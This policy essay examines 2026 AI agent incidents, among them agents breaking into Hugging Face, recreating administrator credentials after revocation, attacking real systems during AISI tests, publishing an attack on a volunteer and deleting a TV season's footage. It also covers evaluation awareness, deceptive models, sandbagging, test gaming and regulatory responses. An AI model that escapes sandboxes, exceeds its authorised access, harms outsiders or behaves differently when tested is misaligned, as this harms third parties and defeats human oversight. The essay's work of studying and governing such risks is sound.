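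OpenAI's new rule gives teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Under that rule, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new rule requires a reason to let a test continue, whereas before the incident tests continued by default. The rule might have mattered even more on June 27, because the staff on duty correctly understood that agents were behind the alert and could not have dismissed it as false.

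That default makes sense when pausing costs little. If a pause costs $1,000 in lost work and a break-in costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above one in 10,000. But a monitor that raises a thousand false alarms a day would cost $1 million a day in pauses, so the rule only works with a fairly accurate monitor.

Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the June 27 decision and the July 19 response.

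Pausing an agent can also cause harm. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the "stop button" that the EU's AI Act requires for some systems, because an agent that places orders or carries out transactions may have no clearly safe state to return to. If someone stops an agent that has cancelled a family's old flights but not yet booked the new ones, the family has no flights. For jobs like this, the developer should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and what it or a person must finish first.

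### Revoking credentials and shutting down models

An account's owner can shut an agent out by revoking its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into the account. This works even if nobody can find the agent, because the owner doesn't need help from the agent's host. Hugging Face shut the intruders out this way before it knew whose agents they were.

To cut off an agent's access, the owner has to find every credential, account and other route it can use. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on July 5, but three days later the agents were back on the internet by another route. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Early on July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

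An agent should have its own credentials. If it uses its owner's password, the owner can't shut it out without changing the password everywhere, and the logs don't show whether the agent or the owner took an action. Amazon employees described Kiro as an extension of its operator, which suggests that the company had this problem.

The company that hosts a model can go further and close a customer's account or switch off the model. Switching off a popular model interrupts everyone who relies on it. OpenAI's research model had few users, so the disruption was small, but finding every copy still took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of models by July 23, but it then found another copy still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

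Nobody can do this to a downloaded model. Its developer can stop offering it, but copies on other people's machines keep working.

### What a backup can't restore

A backup helps only if the agent can't change or delete it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. Keeping a copy on a disk the agent had no permission to change would have cost very little compared with that loss.

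A backup also lacks any changes made after it. If a company saves its database every midnight and an agent deletes it at 5 p.m., restoring the backup loses 17 hours of orders. If the company also keeps a log of every change, it can recover most of those orders.

Restoring a system can also restore its weaknesses. OpenAI's rebuilt service blocked the route agents had used to take control of the old one, and the rebuild happened to erase their message board. Within about two days, agents had found a new way onto the internet and started another board.

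Restoring a backup can't undo the effects of anything that has left the system. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for about an hour before the site's security software removed it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

Harm to a person can be just as hard to undo. In February 2026, a volunteer on a software project rejected a change proposed by an agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that the agent then wrote and published an attack on the volunteer by itself. It was using OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on one's own machine. They don't say who first noticed the attack, how long the agent took or what stopped it.

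The volunteer had almost none of the means in the table. The person running the agent could have stopped it or required approval before it published anything. A company hosting the model could have closed the account, and the website could have taken the post down. The volunteer could only ask them to act. Even a quick removal would not have deleted copies of the post or undone its effect on people who had already read it.

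### Containing the tests themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran their tests without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

AISI's test is the clearest example of the trade-off, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran one challenge 122 times on seven models. In ten runs, agents used this access to take a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

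The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began investigating within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

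The agents hadn't been told to leave outsiders alone either. AISI hadn't thought models with safety training would need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

The companies point out that these conditions don't reflect ordinary use, and some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the model in the normal Codex scaffold with its usual instructions cut the model's tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But testers have to turn such protections off to measure the most a model can do, so the test environment has to provide the safety that the filters normally would.

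Containing a model during testing is difficult because testers don't yet know what it can do. A sandbox strong enough for last year's model may not contain this year's, and its failure may be the first sign that the model has improved. AISI says it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

Adding barriers helps only if they don't share a weakness. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared a service that had one. The company now puts two separate layers of network controls around its riskiest tests.

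AISI is building finer controls on what its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also check that each task can be solved within the rules, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Testing agents on saved copies of websites could keep much of the realism without involving real people, but nobody would answer the agent's emails or review its code, and a capable agent may notice that.

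Mythos 5 shows why testers can't rely on the agent to respect the boundary. In Anthropic's simulation of a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the rules, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, though only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in this case, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems.

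## Can testing be made faster, or deployment be slowed to match it?

Between September 1 and November 20, 2026, METR published at least five substantial reports. Two assessed Anthropic's progress and risks, one examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, and one measured models that were already public. Only the report on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was based on testing done before the model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least three other models in that period.

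### What limits testing

The main shortage seems to be of skilled people. METR's November measurements of agents' abilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, have eleven named contributors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, says METR was hiring heavily.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR has the money to build more long tasks and asks why it hasn't. It also points out that 82 of METR's tasks take a person four minutes or less. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of these, which revealed almost nothing new because it also succeeded on 94% of tasks that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. If the post is right about the money, METR is short of people who can design a week-long task, write a grader that agents can't exploit, and find experts willing to be timed.

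The British and US government testers started with very different budgets. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. These figures are too old to show what either institute can do today.

Some tests also need volunteers. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up programmers with randomised trials, in which each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. METR now considers this method unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, so the results probably understated the effect. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

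Computing power is less of a problem for METR than for most testers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. A university group that wanted to repeat METR's $400,000 review of the Hugging Face transcripts would probably have to pay for it. But free tokens leave METR dependent on the companies it assesses.

Testers may have only brief access to a new model. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project and a contest to train a small language model quickly. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

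### How many teams would it take?

Suppose a thorough test takes one team six weeks, and a model or agent that needs one comes out every two weeks. Three releases arrive in the time a team spends on one, so

teams needed = weeks per test / weeks between releases = 6 / 2 = 3

A single team would finish testing eight or nine of the year's 26 releases, leaving about 17 in the queue. The next release would wait almost two years to be tested, and few people would still be using it by then.

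Three teams can keep up only if releases arrive exactly two weeks apart and no test overruns. In practice, releases cluster, as when Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out within about a week in September. Teams can't save idle time in a quiet month for a busy one, so with three teams the backlog tends to grow. If releases arrive at random and tests vary widely in length (strictly, if the gaps between releases and the lengths of tests both follow exponential distributions), a fourth team cuts the average wait before a test starts to about three weeks, and a fifth cuts it to five days.

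Extra teams don't shorten the test itself. The result still arrives six weeks after the test begins, and a popular agent can gain millions of users in that time. To have the result by release day, testers need the model six weeks earlier.

They could also test some releases less thoroughly. If one release in three got the full six weeks and the others got a one-week check, the average test would take 2.7 weeks, and two teams would be enough. But someone would have to choose which releases got the full test before knowing much about them, and an update that looks small can change what an agent is able to do.

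METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes another way to reduce the number of tests, a plan to assess each company periodically instead of each model. The amount of testing would then depend on the number of companies, however often they release models. But a company may release a risky model just after an assessment ends.

### Shared tools and AI auditors

Much of the work of setting up a test is the same for every tester. AISI's Inspect is free software that handles these shared steps. It gives the agent its tasks, runs its tools in a sandbox, passes the result to a grader and saves the transcript. If five organisations would each need a week to connect their tests to a new model, one of them could share its work and save the other four a week each. Inspect does much less to speed up building the tasks or judging the results. A fault in shared software could also distort everyone's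 scores in the same way.

Anthropic's Petri, also free, automates more of the process. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditing model simulates it for the model under test, writing the user's messages and the results of any tool calls. Another model scores the transcripts so that people can concentrate on the most worrying ones. Testers can try hundreds of situations in the time it would take to write a few by hand.

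METR sees tools like Petri as useful for the simpler part of studying how models tend to behave. The harder part is evaluation awareness, which METR describes as typical of current models. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but is unsure whether they will be feasible. Hundreds of invented conversations may therefore measure, quickly and consistently, how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

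AI can also read transcripts, as METR's automated monitors do when they search for cheating. In one METR experiment, agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, and another model was used to detect it. The second model's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. This is a problem for outside testers, because the models they can use as reviewers may be weaker than the unreleased model they are testing.

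Even perfect AI review would have a limited effect on the queue. Suppose people spend three of a test's six weeks reading transcripts, and AI cuts that by 90%. The test now takes 3.3 weeks, so two teams can do the work of three. Removing the rest of the reading would save only about two more days, and one team still couldn't keep up. People would also have to speed up setup, repairs and analysis.

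### Tests designed by AI

Building a new suite has taken METR about ten months, so AI that could design good tests would help most with saturation. In November, METR reported a trial in which models designed new evaluations and its researchers scored them.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rates the work of recent models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas last year's models were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. If so, the models have improved a lot but have not yet saved the testers any work.

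Weak AI-generated test designs can even slow testing down, because an expert has to read them. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to design a good test and two hours to judge someone else's design. If one AI design in twenty is good, finding it takes 40 hours on average, twice as long as designing a test from scratch. At one in ten, both approaches take 20 hours, and at one in four, finding a good design takes only eight. The share of good designs could therefore rise for a while without helping, then become useful quite suddenly.

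Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where success is hard to verify. In the meantime, testers might get more out of AI by designing the test themselves and having a model write the code, build the environment and look for loopholes in the grader, which is closer to the programming that agents already do well. People would still have to check the model's work, particularly if it is closely related to the model being tested.

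### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The Mythos 5.1 check was short and relied heavily on information from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked inside the company between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

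METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

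Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so access to the unreleased models seems to have changed the testers' minds.

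METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

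The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at exactly that point. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Deep access did not make the results timely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every 3.6 months, it would have doubled in those sixteen weeks.

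An earlier review came after a similar delay. On May 8, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. The review could improve the next report, but it came too late to affect decisions the company made in February.

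Deep assessments take fairly little staff time. An assessment that occupies two and a half people for eleven weeks takes about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing five companies twice a year would take about 275 person-weeks, or six people working full-time. This would cover only how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and tests of hacking or biological risks would need other experts. Still, the example suggests that getting permission from the companies is a bigger obstacle than finding enough staff.

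### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

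The redactions affect some of the most important steps in the argument. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra says its reasons for thinking AI is mainly responsible are missing from the public version. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether progress will speed up further. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project, and she had not seen the full version either.

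The public evidence allows a wider range of answers. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate from Anthropic's index varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis. With models from every developer included, it is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Readers who can't see the non-public evidence have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

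Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason, since a detailed account of what makes research faster might help everyone build dangerous models sooner. However, letting the company under assessment decide what counts as confidential is a weakness. A second independent group could instead read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Competitors would learn little from that, and readers would no longer depend on a single tester.

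In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legally requiring companies to have evaluators working inside them with roughly the access of an employee, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can start before a model is finished, so results could arrive weeks earlier without anyone working faster. But evaluators may find it harder to criticise colleagues they have worked beside for months.

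### Holding back a finished model

A developer can delay deployment if testing can't catch up. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

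OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade. A wait that short seems worthwhile to keep a more deceptive agent away from their email and bank accounts. OpenAI had this option only because it had test results before the planned release.

Anthropic announced several delays on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused launches, a later start for training the next model, and a waiting period before new models help with research. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These delays come at different stages, from training to release, so they help testers in different ways.

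| Delay | What has to wait | What testers can do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Use by customers | Study a finished model and test its replacement |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Wide use by customers | Test finished models and their filters |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Run a short test before the model helps build its successor |
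| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | The start of training | Prepare tests and security for a model that doesn't exist yet |

During a pause in releases, a company can still run the model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A 14-day wait before a new model can do capabilities research does limit internal use, but it still allows safety research, product work and testing.

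### Delaying the next model

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

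The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay in pretraining to have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that they would arrive two to three days later, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. On this estimate, each day of delay postpones dangerous abilities by less than two hours.

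The gap is so large because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Staff and agents can keep finding better training methods, which pretraining can use when it starts in January. The company can also keep improving its existing models through later stages of training.

The 14-day wait affects that research more directly. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period in which AI increasingly takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

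When the longer wait applies would also depend on what counts as a new model. Lifland generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers models with significantly greater capabilities. If small upgrades were exempt, a company could make many of them and use each one immediately.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short, and supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six such waits would add up to 84 days, but the actual delay could well be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

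The delay's value to testers depends only partly on how much it slows AI progress. A 14-day wait is long enough for METR's usual procedure, if METR gets access on the first day. A tester could then find out whether a model sabotages research or hides its abilities before the company relies on it to build the next one. The pretraining delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to build tests, which is useful but much shorter than the ten months METR needs to build a new suite.

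Amodei also argues that setting an example pushes competitors to copy responsible practices, because job candidates, and sometimes customers, prefer companies that have them. Lifland likewise welcomes the 14-day experiment as practice for longer waits, but argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits.

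Outsiders can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay sets a company back. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter described the delay as one of several sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. An evaluator inside Anthropic could help settle this by comparing the training schedule and computing use before and after the decision to delay.

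A company that delays alone also risks losing customers to competitors that don't. To avoid this, *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause related work too. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and they have met agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, developers take part voluntarily and face only public pressure to comply. The scheme also depends on the tests, because a model that hides its abilities wouldn't trigger a pause.

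A single delay helps testers only a little. If five developers each release a model every ten weeks and one of them waits an extra six weeks, the delay postpones about three-fifths of a release. That saves a testing team less than four weeks of work, and then the queue grows as before. For a single team to keep up at six weeks per test, all five developers would have to release every 30 weeks instead of every ten. If each test took two weeks, one team could just keep up with the present rate, as long as the releases were evenly spaced.

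## Must the science of evaluation advance faster than regulation?

A law could slow every developer at once, which a voluntary delay cannot. But a law that requires an agent to pass a test before release can be no better than the test. In their account of the Brookings workshop, Tabassi and colleagues write, "We cannot govern what we cannot measure", and call better evaluation a prerequisite for credible governance of agents.

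Written out as premises, the argument is short:

- Rules for agents depend on measurements of what agents can do and how they behave.
- Present measurements are weak.
- Rules built on weak measurements direct effort to the wrong places or soon go out of date.

People who accept all this still give lawmakers different advice. Some would measure first and regulate later. Some want evaluation research to move faster than the law but don't ask lawmakers to stop. Others would use the law to get the measurements made.

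*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of the view that governments should measure AI's risks before regulating them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers took a milder position in 2024, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy but also for incident reporting and monitoring.

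Tabassi and colleagues come closest to arguing that the science should move faster than regulation. They want a research programme that lets governance keep up with the technology, but they don't tell governments to wait for it. Casper and colleagues want to use the law to produce the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

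### Tests already move faster than law

The science of evaluation can easily advance faster than regulation in the literal sense. The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models about 29 months later, on August 2, 2026. METR's recent evaluation suites have come out about ten months apart, and at that pace nearly three would come out in that time.

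Agents improved much faster than either. If their time horizon doubled every 131 days, which is METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it grew about a hundredfold in those 29 months. Suppose the Act had set a limit at ten times the horizon of the best agent in March 2024. Agents would have passed it after about 14 months, and the Commission could not have enforced it for another 14.

The worry that rules will become outdated is justified for any law that fixes a number or a test. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives an example from China, where a 2024 draft security standard required models to answer a set share of questions from a standard bank "correctly". A developer can train a model to pass such a test, and a high score is then weak evidence about anything beyond the test.

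Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring developers to assess and reduce risks, and leaving the methods to guidance that officials can update. The EU did so for the most powerful general-purpose models. The drawback is vagueness: Gardhouse and Oueslati report that these duties already apply, but developers still don't know, for example, how far a risk assessment must cover the agents that other companies may build on their model.

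### When is a weak rule better than none?

Let B be the harm that a perfect rule would prevent each year, e the share of that harm that the actual rule prevents, and C the yearly cost of complying with it. While lawmakers prepare a better rule, the present one is worth having if

e × B > C

Suppose the harm, B, is $100 million a year. Because the tests are poor, a rule requiring them before every release might prevent 10% of that harm and cost $30 million, for a net loss of $20 million. A duty to report incidents might prevent only 5% but cost $1 million, for a net gain of $4 million. Weak measurement lowers e, the share of harm prevented, which is a good argument against expensive rules but a poor one against cheap ones.

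Casper and colleagues draw a similar line between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

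The formula leaves out two effects. A bad rule may be hard to repeal, which is a reason to wait, but a rule may also produce evidence that makes later rules more effective, which is a reason to act. People disagree most about B. Casado considers the discussion of AI's added risks still largely hypothetical. Casper and colleagues reply that unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successful flights are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 28%.

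### Will the evidence arrive without a law?

The advice to measure first depends on good measurements arriving while everyone waits. Casper and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and publishing it can hurt them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

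Problems that are easy to measure also get more attention. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate the group with worse traits. A government that acted only on existing evidence would tend to address the insults and miss the associations.

Events in 2026 give the extra premise some support, but not much. Companies shared evidence without a law requiring it, but they decided how much to share. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their agents' break-ins, and METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks with no legal right of access. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both companies also voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office judged the documents insufficient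 and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. That history is a good reason to check who benefits from a delay. It doesn't show that Casado or Newsom is wrong, since an honest person could make the same argument.

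Casper and colleagues propose 15 duties for developers. They respond to the objection that these would be a burden by arguing that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones. This argument is less convincing for a ten-person company that builds an agent on someone else's model. Casper and colleagues would apply most of the duties only to frontier systems, and they defend cost and computing power as rough ways to identify those systems. This would exempt the small company from most of the duties, but it would also miss an agent whose danger comes from the tools and permissions the company adds.

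Casper and colleagues checked seven governments' progress on the 15 goals as of February 2025. The EU had fully met nine, and Britain and the US had each met one, by having a government AI institute. Only the EU required developers to report how their systems were used after release and what effects they had.

### A test can show danger more easily than safety

Breaking into a test server proves that an agent can do so, but failing to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't. The clearest example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

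A law can therefore rely on a test that finds a dangerous ability, but shouldn't clear a model just because a test found nothing. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as testers judge models only by observed behaviour. If they are right, a government that waits for a reliable upper bound on ability may never get one.

Regulators may not need a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails tasks far easier than a dangerous one probably can't do the dangerous one. But the gap in difficulty has to be large, since a new scaffold alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate 14-fold. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers could in principle judge whether people can misuse a model, if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. They see no comparable standard for an AI system that acts against its developer's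 wishes on its own.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, there are three main ones:

- The testers have thought of every way the model could do serious harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

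If an argument depends on three independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, each claim would need to be about 99.7% certain.

Developers who use tests to forecast the abilities of future models have to assume more, including that a warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability does. This affects how often a law should require testing. Suppose the warning sign comes 3.6 months ahead, a thorough test takes six weeks (1.4 months), and the law requires one every six months. The result arrives in time only if a test happens to start within 2.2 months of the warning sign's appearance, which has a chance of about 37%. To be sure of catching it, the law would need

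longest safe interval = warning time − length of test = 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2 months

Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict the warning time, or be sure that there will be any.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal could be very strict. They would make developers show that their case for safety holds, and they want high-risk development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also say that nobody currently knows how to justify some of those assumptions for systems that act autonomously. Casado starts from the same weak measurements but would let development continue under existing rules until someone understands the added risks. They disagree about who should have the burden of proof while the risks are uncertain, and better measurement would settle that only if it were good enough to make one side's burden easy to meet.

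### Tests with an expiry date

A rule can also spoil the measurement it relies on. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recall how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently in tests, and training can produce such a model without anyone intending it.

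Private tasks like METR's keep a test useful for longer, though not indefinitely, because developers can train on similar tasks. Gasser and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that there is no barrier to a model adapting to an AI evaluation.

Gasser and colleagues want regulators to plan for this decline. Regulators would use several measures instead of one overall score, because an agent can become more capable and less safe at the same time. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each test still measures what it is supposed to. They would look for signs such as sudden saturation, leading systems with nearly identical scores, or scores that rise while results in real use don't. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause, so that it expires on a set date unless someone has rechecked it.

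A test suite with room for three doublings of the time horizon, at 3.6 months each, stays informative for 10.8 months. Regulators would then rely on an uninformative test for about five weeks under a one-year sunset clause, and for more than a year under a two-year clause.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. If the testing requirement lapses too, developers gain from every delay in building new tests. If releases have to stop, a shortage of test designers could hold up harmless products. One compromise would be to let companies keep selling their existing agents but bar them from giving those agents new powers until the new test is available.

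Medical regulation offers a model for products that change often. Gasser and colleagues describe guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration under which a plan must set out in advance how an AI medical device will change in use and how to check each change. A company that adds a payment tool to its agent could follow the same procedure by agreeing on a test for the tool before the update.

### Registering models and agents

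Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, would start by requiring developers to register any frontier model they want to offer in a country. Registration would not require them to run any tests. They would tell the government how much computing power and data they used, what tests they had done, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and use it to build up its own expertise.

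Businesses that bought access to the model would have to check that it was registered, or face penalties. If a serious danger was discovered, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It would work quickly if software checked the registration every time a customer used the model, but it would be hard to enforce on downloaded copies.

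Hadfield also proposes a register of agents. It would link each agent to a responsible person or company, much as a company register tells people where to send legal papers when they want to sue a business. If the owner of the OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer in February 2026 had registered it, the register might have helped the volunteer. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because an agent that breaks into a computer is unlikely to identify itself.

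A register of products for sale would also have omitted the unreleased research model behind that break-in. Casper and colleagues would require developers to register frontier systems whether or not they planned to release them, which is a better design for the dangers of 2026.

Another of Hadfield's proposals, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, depends much more on measurement. In a regulatory market, the government sets a required outcome, for example that a terrorist group must not find it easier to build a biological weapon with a model than without AI. Licensed private firms compete to turn that outcome into tests and technical requirements, and each AI company chooses and pays a firm to regulate it. The government doesn't have to write the tests, and the fees could attract people and money that testing now lacks.

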